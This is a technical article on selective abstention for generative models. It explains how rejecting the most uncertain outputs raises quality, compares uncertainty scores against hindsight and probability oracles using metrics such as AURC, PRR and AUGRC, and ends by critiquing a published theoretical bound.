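# Rejecting the most uncertain outputs of generative models: how much quality it gains and how far it falls short of an oracle

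## What is selective abstention, and why does it raise quality?

Selective abstention means withholding the outputs of a generative model that look most likely to be bad and releasing the rest. A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new text, images or other material. Such models make mistakes that often look as polished as their correct work. If each output has a score that tends to be higher for bad outputs, an operator can discard the highest-scoring share, and the remaining outputs will be better on average than the full set. However, the requests that led to the discarded outputs go unanswered. How much quality improves for a given number of unanswered requests depends on how well the score separates bad outputs from good ones. The natural standard of comparison is an oracle, a hypothetical ranker that already knows which outputs are wrong.

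Other names for the practice include "reject option", "selective prediction" and "selective generation". "Abstention" alone can have a broader meaning. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any refusal by a language model to answer, including refusals based on human values rather than doubt about the facts.

### The parts of the procedure

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the request and the text so far. A decoding procedure picks one, appends it and repeats until it picks an end marker. The product of the output's token probabilities is the sequence probability, which *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes as a common measure of the model's uncertainty.

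Checking whether abstention helps requires grading every output with a procedure called the correctness function. For computer code, it can be a set of tests that the program passes or fails. For translations and summaries, it is usually a score on a scale. Free-text answers are harder to grade because the same answer can have many valid wordings. Lee and colleagues point out that requiring an exact match with one reference answer marks most of these wordings wrong, so they check whether the generated answer logically implies the reference. In all these cases, the correctness function is available only during evaluation, because a system in daily use has no reference answer to compare with.

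The system gives each output, or the request behind it, an uncertainty score that is meant to be higher when the output is more likely to be bad. Many papers use confidence instead, which is the same score with the sign reversed. The operator picks a threshold, and under the usual rule, given in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the system answers if the score is at or below the threshold and abstains otherwise.

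Coverage is the fraction of outputs that the system keeps, and the rejection rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the kept outputs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as (C + E)/N and selective risk as E/(C + E), where N is the number of questions, C the number of correct answers released and E the number of wrong answers released. If a system receives 1,000 requests and releases 700 answers, 70 of them wrong, its coverage is 70%, its rejection rate is 30% and its selective risk is 10%. A system that refuses everything makes no mistakes, but its selective risk is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so selective risk means little unless coverage is reported with it.

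The rejection curve shows how the average quality of the remaining outputs changes as the threshold is lowered step by step. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) made this point about image classifiers, where a score that is a very poor probability estimate can still be used for rejection if it ranks predictions well.

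### Two neighbouring techniques

Selective abstention compares outputs across many different requests, while best-of-N selection draws several answers to one request and returns the most promising. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists both as uses of uncertainty scores, but a score that works for one may not work for the other. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) test six scores computed from the prompt alone, because such scores may capture how difficult or ambiguous a prompt is. A score like this could separate hard requests from easy ones and so be useful for rejection, but it can't help choose among answers to the same request because it gives them all the same value.

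The other related method is to train a model to write "I don't know", which changes the model that produces the answers. Terven and colleagues compare this method with a filter on a fixed model. The filter leaves the answers unchanged and only decides which ones to show. This makes the effect of abstention easy to analyse, because the average quality of the full set of answers is a fixed starting point.

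### Why the average goes up

Let Q be the grade of an output (1 for right and 0 for wrong, or a value on a scale), and let K be 1 if the system keeps the output and 0 if it rejects it. Coverage, c, is the average of K. The average quality of the kept outputs is the average of Q × K divided by c. The covariance of Q and K, which measures whether they go up and down together, is the average of Q × K minus the average of Q times c. Putting the two together gives

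mean quality of kept outputs = mean quality of all outputs + Cov(Q, K) / c

This follows from algebra and holds for any model, score and correctness function. The gain comes entirely from the covariance term. Rejecting outputs at random makes K independent of Q, so on average the covariance is zero and quality doesn't change, however many outputs are rejected. The covariance is positive if the score tends to keep good outputs and negative if it tends to keep bad ones, in which case the operator loses coverage and gets worse outputs.

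Equivalently, the gain equals the rejection rate multiplied by the difference in average quality between kept and rejected outputs. Rejecting 5% of outputs can therefore raise average accuracy by at most five percentage points, and only if every rejected output is wrong and every kept output is right.

Suppose ten outputs, ordered from most to least certain, are graded right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. Six of the ten are right. Selective abstention rejects the least certain outputs first.

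| Outputs kept | Output just rejected | Right among the kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 6 | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 6 | 66.7% |
| 8 | wrong | 6 | 75% |
| 7 | right | 5 | 71.4% |
| 6 | right | 4 | 66.7% |
| 5 | wrong | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | right | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | right | 2 | 66.7% |
| 2 | wrong | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | right | 1 | 100% |

When the system keeps five of the ten outputs, the average of Q × K is 4/10, and the covariance is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing by the coverage of 0.5 gives a gain of 0.2, which raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. Reversing the score makes the system keep the five *least* certain outputs. Only two of those are right, so accuracy falls from 60% by the same amount, to 40%.

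The curve does not rise steadily. Rejecting an output raises the average quality of the rest only if that output was worse than average, so rejecting a wrong output raises accuracy and rejecting a right one lowers it. An operator who keeps six outputs here gets fewer answers and lower accuracy than one who keeps eight. In a set of thousands, the fluctuations from single outputs disappear, but the curve can still dip if the model is confidently wrong about a whole class of requests.

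Real uncertainty scores sometimes yield no gain. Rathnasuriya and Yang ranked programs from several code-writing models by the models' own certainty. On a set of 378 introductory Python tasks, CodeLlama's programs passed their tests 46.0% of the time, and its most certain tenth passed 65.79% of the time. OpenCoder's programs passed 71.2% of the time overall, but its most certain quarter passed only 67.37% of the time. That quarter is about 95 programs, of which roughly four fewer passed than would be expected from a random pick of the same size, a difference that chance could explain. The result is better evidence that the score carried no information about OpenCoder's errors than that it ranked the programs in the wrong order. Either way, withholding the other three quarters of the output would not have raised the pass rate.

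The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares scores for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 0.369 with a score based on average log-likelihood and 0.271 when the model checked its own answer. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the self-check was better than that baseline (0.395 against 0.444) but worse than another likelihood score (0.375). The paper warns that a self-check does harm where it gives wrong answers relatively more confidence, which is the negative covariance described earlier.

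### A case: medical exam questions in English and Arabic

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, November 2026) tested two small open models on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice medical questions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, an Arabic-extended model built on Llama 2. Mariya took the option letter to which each model gave the highest probability as its answer, without having the model generate text, and ranked the questions by the margin between the top two log-probabilities. A narrow margin counts as high uncertainty.

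The table gives the error rate among the answered questions as coverage falls.

| Model and language | All questions | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.439 | 0.386 | 0.308 | 0.217 | 0.098 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.570 | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.443 | 0.354 |
| Jais, English | 0.631 | 0.615 | 0.590 | 0.551 | 0.448 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.692 | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.634 | 0.543 |

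All four rows improve at every step, but by very different amounts. Withholding four fifths of the answers cuts Qwen's error rate in English from more than four in ten to one in ten. Jais, with the same fraction withheld on the same English questions, is still wrong on almost half of the answers it gives.

Even Qwen's result loses many correct answers. At 20% coverage, it answers about 563 questions and gets about 508 right. Over the full set it got about 1,580 right, so the filter withheld roughly 1,070 correct answers, two thirds of the total. Only 52% of the rejected answers were wrong, so although the score selected a very reliable fifth of the answers, it did not isolate the errors.

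The gap between the models comes partly from the quality of the ranking. The AUROC of a score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In English, it was 0.734 for Qwen and 0.600 for Jais. Jais also chose option C for 49.0% of the English questions, although C was correct for only 21.9%. This bias toward C probably doesn't fully explain the poor ranking, because in Arabic a different way of reading the option letters cut the share of C answers from 59.6% to 28.5% but hardly changed the AUROC.

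Qwen's stated probabilities were badly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often it was right. It gave more than 99% confidence to its answers on 68.9% of the English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. Mariya removed most of this miscalibration by dividing all the log-probabilities by a single constant. This division does not change the order of the margins, so it would not change any figure in the table. For Jais, the same correction produced well-calibrated confidence, but it was close to chance level for most questions and so was not much use for deciding which ones to answer.

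The Arabic and English questions come from different exams, with different subjects and levels, so the table cannot show that the language itself makes rejection harder, and Mariya does not say that it does. Comparing the two models within one language is safer because both answered the same questions, although their prompts differed. A second limit is that picking a letter is much simpler than writing an answer, since a model that writes freely can spread its probability over many wordings of the same correct reply.

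### From printed characters to generated text

The reject option began in character recognition. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of worn and smudged characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow sought the system that minimises either expected cost or the error rate at a given rejection rate. The second aim still underlies every rejection curve. Chow (1970) set out an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. In the same year, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, worked out how rejection changes the theoretical bounds on a classifier's error.

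Chow's analysis assumed full knowledge of the underlying probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied what a system can achieve with only a sample of training examples. They adopted the term "selective classification" and called the relationship between coverage and error the risk-coverage trade-off. Their main results concern the extreme case of a classifier that must never err, assuming that a perfect rule exists. The best strategy is to keep every rule that fits the training data and reject any input on which those rules disagree. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of rejected inputs shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples, but with an infinite number, in some cases the system must reject everything. They also noted that this strategy is not equivalent to thresholding a confidence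 score, which they called a commonly used heuristic.

The heuristic still became the more common choice because it takes little compute and works with an existing model. Geifman and El-Yaniv brought it to deep neural networks in 2017. Using only the largest probability in the network's final layer as the score, they cut an image classifier's error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, from 6.5% to under 1% while it still answered more than 78% of the inputs. On the larger ImageNet collection, they compared this score with one that measures how much the network's response varies when parts of it are randomly switched off. At 60% coverage, the error was 10% with the simple score and more than 20% with the more elaborate one.

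Classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes their outputs easy to grade. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) extended the method to summaries and translations in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, calling it "selective generation". They plotted average quality against the share of outputs removed, with human raters grading the summaries from 1 to 5. They credited similar curves from 2020, which used only automatic grades. In a product, they wrote, abstaining could mean hiding the generated text or turning off the summary or translation feature. They also tested a summariser trained on BBC news articles on a mix of those articles, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. When they filtered by their combined score, the Reddit stories and chat dialogues were removed first and the BBC articles were kept longest.

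*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to question answering with the chat model Llama 2. Its uncertainty score measured how much several sampled answers to a question differed in meaning. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, rejecting the most uncertain 5% of answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 86.0%, and rejecting 25% raised it to 92.6%. By the identity above, about 60% of the answers in that 25% were right. An oracle ranking, which rejects every wrong answer before any right one, would have reached 100% accuracy by rejecting 15.6%.

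## How is the gap to an oracle measured?

In the TriviaQA test by Tomani and colleagues, rejecting 5% of the answers raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. An oracle would have raised it by 4.4 points, so the uncertainty score achieved about 36% of the possible gain. At a rejection rate of 25%, the share was 53%. Because the share changes with the rejection rate, researchers usually report a single number averaged over many rejection rates. They use several such measures, and which of two uncertainty scores is better can depend on the measure.

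### The hindsight oracle's curve

The comparison is with a hindsight oracle, which ranks outputs by their actual grades. Suppose a model is correct on a fraction *a* of its outputs. When coverage *c* is at most *a*, the oracle can keep only correct outputs, so accuracy is 1. At higher coverage it must also keep wrong ones, and accuracy is *a*/*c*. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the distance between this curve and a real score's curve the selective classification gap. The gap is zero at full coverage, because every output is kept under either ranking.

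The area under the oracle's curve is its average accuracy over all coverages:

area = ∫₀ᵃ 1 dc + ∫ₐ¹ (a/c) dc = a − a ln a

Random rejection leaves accuracy at *a* at every coverage, so its area is *a*. The oracle's average gain over random rejection is therefore −a ln a, which is 0.306 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.049 for one that is right 95% of the time. The gain is largest when the model is right about 37% of the time. It shrinks at higher accuracy because there are fewer errors to remove, and at lower accuracy because there are fewer right outputs to keep.

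Unlike the oracle, a real uncertainty score is computed without the grades. Part of the gap may therefore be impossible to close, even with a ranker based on each output's true chance of being right.

When grades lie on a scale, the oracle sorts the outputs by grade and rejects the worst first. The tests in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) use this oracle. If q(s) is the grade of the output at position s, where positions run from 0 for the best output to 1 for the worst, the average quality at coverage c is (1/c) ∫₀ᶜ q(s) ds. The earlier curve is the special case in which q is 1 up to *a* and 0 afterwards.

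With graded outputs, the oracle's curve no longer depends only on the average grade, but also on how the grades are distributed. For example, if six of ten outputs have a grade of 1 and four have a grade of 0, the average is 0.6, and rejecting the worst four raises it to 1. If five have a grade of 0.7 and five have a grade of 0.5, the average is also 0.6, but rejecting the worst four raises it only to 0.667.

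In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) found both patterns in real data. Their speech recognisers transcribed between 55% and 75% of the recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of books read aloud, with a word error rate of 10% or less. A few transcripts were much worse, so an oracle could cut the average error quickly by rejecting them. The grades of their machine translations were spread much more evenly, and the oracle did little better than random rejection. When the speech recognisers transcribed meetings instead of books, their errors were also spread evenly and the oracle's curve looked like the one for translation, so the task itself did not cause the difference.

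### Areas, differences and ratios

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, wrote that there was no consensus on how to measure the quality of rankings by confidence. They proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. Their example classifier sorted small pictures from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes and used the network's largest output probability as the confidence score. On 10,000 test images, its error rate was about 29% at full coverage and 6% at half coverage. The oracle makes no errors until coverage passes 71%, and its AURC is 0.048.

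For an error rate *e*, the oracle's AURC is approximately e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e), which is one minus the accuracy area derived above. It differs from one problem to the next, so Geifman and colleagues subtracted it. The result is the excess AURC, or E-AURC:

E-AURC = AURC of the score − AURC of the oracle

It is zero for a perfect ranking. Rabanser and Papernot point out that it equals their selective classification gap integrated over all coverages.

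E-AURC is 0 for the oracle, but for a random score it is −a ln a, where a is the model's accuracy. At 95% accuracy this is 0.049, so a random score on an accurate model can get a better E-AURC than a useful score on a weak one. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, removed this problem by dividing E-AURC by its value for a random score. The resulting normalised AURC (NAURC) is 0 for the oracle and 1 for a random score.

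Research on language models more often uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR):

PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

The areas lie under curves of quality against the rejection rate. A PRR of 1 means the score matches the oracle, 0 means it does no better than random rejection, and a negative value means it does worse than random. If the curve shows the accuracy of the kept outputs at every rejection rate, PRR equals 1 − NAURC.

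### Replacing outputs or removing them

PRR refers to two different calculations. Malinin and Gales, who credit the ratio to 2017 and 2019 papers by Malinin and co-workers, sorted a model's outputs from most to least uncertain and replaced them one by one with the reference answers. They then plotted the average quality of the whole set, including the replacements. This models a system that passes doubtful cases to a person who always gets them right. Rejecting outputs at random also improves the average, because some of the replaced outputs were wrong, and the error falls in a straight line from the model's error rate to zero as more outputs are replaced.

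Later benchmarks for language models leave the rejected outputs out of the average. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues lower the uncertainty threshold step by step and average the quality of the outputs that remain below it. The resulting removal curve is flat for random rejection. Agnimo and colleagues also use the removal curve, and they cite Malinin and Gales, along with Vashurin and colleagues, as precedents for the ratio.

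With right-or-wrong grading, the error on the replacement curve equals the selective risk multiplied by the coverage. In the earlier example, 70 of the 700 released answers were wrong, so the selective risk was 10%, but the released errors were only 7% of all 1,000 requests. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this second figure, the rate at which the system as a whole lets errors through, the generalized risk. The selective risk describes how far a user can trust a released answer.

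### The link between PRR and AUROC

The area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage is the AUGRC. Traub and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for AURC and showed how it follows from the error rate and the AUROC. The easiest way to see the connection is to draw two outputs at random and let the first set the threshold, so that the system keeps every output at least as certain as that one. The AUGRC is the probability that the second output is both kept and wrong. There are two ways for this to happen:

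- Both outputs are wrong, which has probability e², and the second is the more certain of the two, which is true half the time. This contributes e²/2.
- The first output is right and the second is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e), and the score treats the wrong one as more certain, which has probability 1 − AUROC. This contributes e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC).

Adding them gives

AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + e²/2

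An oracle has an AUROC of 1, which leaves e²/2. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5, which gives e/2. PRR on the replacement curve is the improvement over random divided by the oracle's improvement over random:

PRR = (e/2 − AUGRC) / (e/2 − e²/2) = 2 × AUROC − 1

The error rate cancels out, which supports Malinin and Gales's remark that their ratio does not depend on the model's accuracy. For right-or-wrong grading, replacement PRR therefore adds nothing to AUROC except a scale on which random rejection scores 0.

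The equivalence no longer holds when outputs are graded on a scale, because AUROC needs two classes. To use it, researchers must pick a quality threshold above which an output counts as right. Vashurin and colleagues object that this choice has been quite arbitrary and makes results from different papers incomparable. Agnimo and colleagues graded long encyclopaedic answers by how many supported claims each contained. For AUROC, they counted an answer as an error if its grade was below 0.5, but they kept the full grade for PRR.

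Unlike accuracy, AUROC can be lower on a mixture of tasks than on any of the tasks alone. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, which tests scores on language models that write calls to software functions. One of their scores, the average uncertainty per token, had a mean AUROC of 0.74 on each of two tasks and 0.71 on the two combined. The drop is smaller than the typical sampling error for a single model, so it illustrates the problem more than it proves it. But the problem is general, because a single threshold has to serve every task. If a score is generally higher on one task than on another, right outputs from the first can get higher uncertainty scores than wrong outputs from the second. By the identity above, replacement PRR can also be lower on a mixture than on any single task.

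### One ranking, many numbers

The ten outputs in the example, ranked from most to least certain, are right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. They form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong output. The right output ranks higher in 18 of these pairs, so AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75.

As the outputs are replaced one by one, the number of errors left in the set is 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Dividing these counts by ten and joining the points with straight lines gives the replacement curve. The area under it, the AUGRC, is 0.14, compared with 0.20 for random rejection and 0.08 for the oracle. PRR is therefore (0.20 − 0.14)/(0.20 − 0.08) = 0.50, which matches the value from the identity.

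For the removal curve, accuracy averaged over the ten possible coverages is 0.761 for the score, 0.887 for the oracle and 0.600 for random rejection, so the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is (0.761 − 0.600)/(0.887 − 0.600), or 0.56. The formula a − a ln a would give 0.906 for the oracle because it assumes a very large set. Averaging only over rejection rates from 0 to 50% lowers PRR to 0.47.

A second ranking of the same outputs shows how much these choices matter. It puts one wrong output at the top, then all six right ones, then the other three wrong ones. Again, 18 of the 24 pairs are in the correct order.

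| Metric | Original ranking | One wrong output on top |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| PRR, replacement curve | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.239 | 0.358 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.126 | 0.245 |
| NAURC (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| PRR, removal curve, all rejection rates | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| PRR, removal curve, up to 70% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
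| PRR, removal curve, up to 50% | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The first three metrics score the two rankings equally, the next four strongly favour the original, and the last two favour the alternative. The single confident error causes this disagreement. Accuracy is zero when the system keeps only that output and 50% when it keeps two. A curve that stops at 50% rejection excludes both points.

Both verdicts are valid, because the better ranking depends on how many requests the operator answers. The alternative ranking is as accurate as the original or more so whenever the operator answers at least half of the requests. If the operator releases only the most certain fifth of outputs, the original gives 100% accuracy and the alternative gives 50%.

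For a fixed set of outputs graded right or wrong, these seven metrics fall into two groups, and the metrics within each group always rank competing uncertainty scores in the same order. The first group is AUROC, AUGRC and replacement PRR. The second is AURC, E-AURC, NAURC and removal PRR over all rejection rates, and its ranking can differ from that of the first.

Removal PRR also depends partly on the model's accuracy. Placing nine more right outputs alongside each right one in the original ranking raises accuracy to 94% and removal PRR to 0.62. Doing the same with the wrong outputs instead lowers accuracy to 13% and removal PRR to 0.48. AUROC remains 0.75 in both cases. These shifts are modest but as large as many of the differences between scores that papers report.

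### Where the curve stops

Papers from 2026 differ in how much of the curve they count. Agnimo and colleagues use all rejection rates from 0 to 100%. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, stop at 75%, arguing that rejecting everything is impractical in real applications. Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, count only rejection rates up to 50% because they consider higher rates typically impractical.

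Stopping early also avoids the noisy points at high rejection rates. With 2,000 test outputs, the point at 99% rejection is an average over 20 of them, so a few lucky or unlucky grades can change it a lot. But stopping early also hides the errors a model makes when it is most confident, and an operator in a high-stakes setting may care about exactly those errors. Raising the limit can either lower or raise PRR. In the original ten-output ranking, PRR is 0.47 with a limit of 50%, 0.39 with a limit of 75% (which allows seven of the ten outputs to be rejected) and 0.56 with no limit.

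The cut-off is one of several reasons why PRRs from different papers cannot be compared. Seleznyov and colleagues report an average PRR of 0.544 for sequence probability on a mix of question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation. Goloburda and colleagues report 0.580 for the same score on questions with a single correct answer. The two studies use different cut-offs, models and tasks. The first also grades several tasks by word overlap with a reference, while the second has GPT-5 judge each answer as correct or incorrect. Readers therefore cannot tell from these figures whether sequence probability worked better in one study than in the other. Comparing scores within one paper is much safer, because they are all evaluated on the same outputs with the same grades and cut-off.

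### Should a metric reward accuracy?

A long-running complaint about AURC is that it falls both when the score ranks outputs better and when the model makes fewer mistakes. E-AURC was meant to separate these effects, but it still depends on accuracy, so some researchers recommended AUROC instead. Rabanser and Papernot review this dispute and note that a higher AUROC does not guarantee a better accuracy-coverage curve, so a method tuned for AUROC can lose selective accuracy.

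Traub and colleagues reply that a metric should reflect both the model's accuracy and how well the score ranks its outputs. Rejection aims to prevent silent failures, which are wrong outputs released without warning, and a model can avoid these by making fewer errors as well as by flagging them. Accuracy and ranking are also hard to separate in practice because some scores require training the model differently, and AUROC alone could favour a score whose training made the model worse. For example, a model with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 ranks its outputs better than one with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.70, but its AUGRC is 0.087 against 0.016, so it lets through more than five times as many errors on average.

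Their objection to AURC is therefore that it gives confident errors too much weight, not that it combines accuracy and ranking. In a list of N outputs ranked from most to least confident, a wrong one at position t adds (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)/N to AURC. With 10,000 outputs, an error at the top counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle in AURC, and about twice as much in AUGRC.

This can give a system a better AURC even when it is worse on both counts. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared DG-Res, a score that a network learns during training, with a score based on repeated predictions while parts of the network are randomly switched off. DG-Res had higher accuracy and a better AUROC, but the other score had a better AURC. The difference came from a few confident errors among the 446 that DG-Res made. The images in question were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so DG-Res's worse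 AURC may partly reflect labelling errors.

The choice of metric also affected their wider comparison of 13 scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three on five of the six. Rankings under each metric were stable across 500 random resamples of the test data, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The metrics therefore disagree, but AUGRC is not necessarily the right one for every purpose. Giving confident errors extra weight makes sense for a system that will answer only its most certain cases, and Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as the figure to report once an operator has fixed a threshold.

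When the model itself changes, reporting a metric of each kind can prevent a wrong conclusion. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, with and without a prompt to reason step by step before answering. It computed several uncertainty scores from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. On two difficult sets of questions, MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision, reasoning improved the AUGRC of these scores but worsened their PRR. AUGRC improved only where reasoning made the model substantially more accurate. The system let through fewer errors overall, but its scores were worse at identifying the errors that remained.

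## Could any real score match the oracle?

A real score usually can't match the hindsight oracle, which ranks outputs by grades that nobody has when the system must decide what to release. A fairer standard is the probability oracle, a hypothetical ranker that uses each output's true chance of being right, given the information a score may use. For a row of fair coin tosses, the hindsight oracle would rank the coins by how they landed, but the probability oracle would have only the same 50% chance for each coin. No real score can close the gap between the two oracles.

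### The best possible ranking

Let p be an output's true chance of being right. Suppose a system keeps an output with p = 0.6 and rejects another with p = 0.8. Swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and adds 0.2 to the expected number of right outputs kept. The operator can repeat such swaps, raising expected accuracy each time, until no rejected output has a higher p than a kept one. The kept set then has the highest expected accuracy possible at that coverage, and it is the same set that the probability oracle keeps.

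The argument applies at every coverage and gives the same ranking each time, so no other score has a higher expected curve at any point. The probability oracle therefore has the best expected result on all the metrics in the previous section, although a real score can beat it by luck on a finite test set. The argument also holds for grades on a scale if p is the expected grade.

A score can rank this well without equaling p, as long as it puts the outputs in the same order. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that such a score yields the optimal rule under three versions of the rejection problem, including one that sets a minimum coverage. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) derives an optimal rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests. The rule ranks each output by how many times more common its observed features are among right outputs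 than among wrong ones. This ratio is p/(1 − p) times a constant, so it gives the same order as p.

### How high the ceiling is

Suppose the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the model is right half of the time. At coverage c, the probability oracle keeps the outputs with chances between 1 − c and 1, and their average accuracy is 1 − c/2. The area under its curve is

∫₀¹ (1 − c/2) dc = 0.75

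Random rejection has an area of 0.5. The hindsight oracle has an area of about 0.847, by the formula a − a ln a. The highest expected PRR for any score is therefore (0.75 − 0.5)/(0.847 − 0.5), or 0.72. On the replacement curve, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.67.

The ceiling depends on how the chances are distributed. In all four cases below, the model is right half the time and the hindsight oracle has the same curve.

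| True chances of being right | Probability oracle's accuracy at 50% coverage | Area under its curve | Highest expected PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are 1, half are 0 | 100% | 0.847 | 1 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Half are 0.75, half are 0.25 | 75% | 0.673 | 0.50 |
| All are 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a score could do. The PRR of 0.58 that Goloburda and colleagues reported for sequence probability could be far below the best possible value or close to it. A researcher would need to know the true chances to tell which.

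### The ceiling depends on the available information

Suppose a language model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" half of the time and "Sydney" the other half. A score that uses only the question gives both answers the same value. Given only the question, each answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, so even the probability oracle cannot separate them. A score that also uses the answer might separate them, because the chance of being right given both the question and the answer is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". With that information, the probability oracle would match the hindsight oracle.

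Suppose a model always answers half of its questions correctly and answers each of the others correctly 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%. A question-only score can reject the difficult questions first, but it cannot tell the right answers to them from the wrong ones, so its expected PRR is at most 0.80. A score that also uses the model's answer could reach a PRR of 1 if every question has a settled correct answer.

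A real score may still not reach that higher ceiling. A ranker that doesn't know Australian geography can't tell from the words "Canberra" and "Sydney" which is right, and the model's mistake suggests that its knowledge is unreliable too. A score that uses only one number, such as the sequence probability, has a lower ceiling, because p is then the share of right outputs among all those with the same number. Extra information never lowers the ceiling, since a ranker can ignore it.

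Evaluators can estimate the question-only ceiling by drawing many answers to each question, grading them, and using the fraction correct as p. This doesn't work for scores that use the answer, because each question-answer pair usually has only one grade.

### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot try to explain why real scores fall short of the hindsight oracle. They attribute the selective classification gap to five sources:

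- **Bayes noise:** the input does not fully determine the right label, so even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes.
- **Approximation error:** the model is too limited to learn the best rule.
- **Ranking error:** the score keeps the wrong outputs, which costs accuracy compared with the probability oracle at the same coverage.
- **Statistical noise:** a finite test set gives only an estimate of the gap. This error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of test examples.
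- **Practical imperfections:** training stops short of the best solution, or the data in use differ from the training data.

They combine these sources into an upper bound. In their simplest setting, every input has a true label of 0 or 1. Let η be the probability that the label is 1, and let p again be the chance that the model's prediction is right. If the model predicts 1, p equals η, and if it predicts 0, p equals 1 − η. With unlimited test data and no practical imperfections, the bound is

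gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error

Bayes noise is the average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over the kept inputs, and approximation error is the average of |p − η| over the same inputs.

This bound is false as printed. Suppose every input has a 0.4 chance of having label 1 and the model always predicts 1, so its accuracy is 0.4. At a coverage of 0.4, the hindsight oracle keeps only correct predictions, so its accuracy is 1. Selecting by any real score gives an expected accuracy of 0.4, which leaves a gap of 0.6. Bayes noise is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, approximation error is 0 because p equals η, and ranking error is 0 because the model is equally likely to be right on every input. The three terms add up to 0.4, which is less than the gap.

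The proof wrongly treats an average as a count. It assumes that a model with 40% accuracy must be certain to be right on at least 40% of inputs, but in this example it is not certain to be right on any. A later step drops the difference between the two oracles on the grounds that the other terms already account for it. The October 2025 version of the paper contains this proof, and the same bound appears in Rabanser's doctoral thesis.

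The approximation term has a separate flaw. If an input certainly has label 0 and the model correctly predicts 0, then p is 1 and η is 0, so a perfect prediction adds an error of 1. A natural repair is to replace the term with max(η, 1 − η) − p, the accuracy lost by not choosing the more likely label. In the earlier example, this adds 0.2 and brings the total to 0.6. But Bayes noise plus the repaired term always equals the selective risk, so the repaired bound is true only because the hindsight oracle's accuracy cannot exceed 1, and it does not show what causes the gap.

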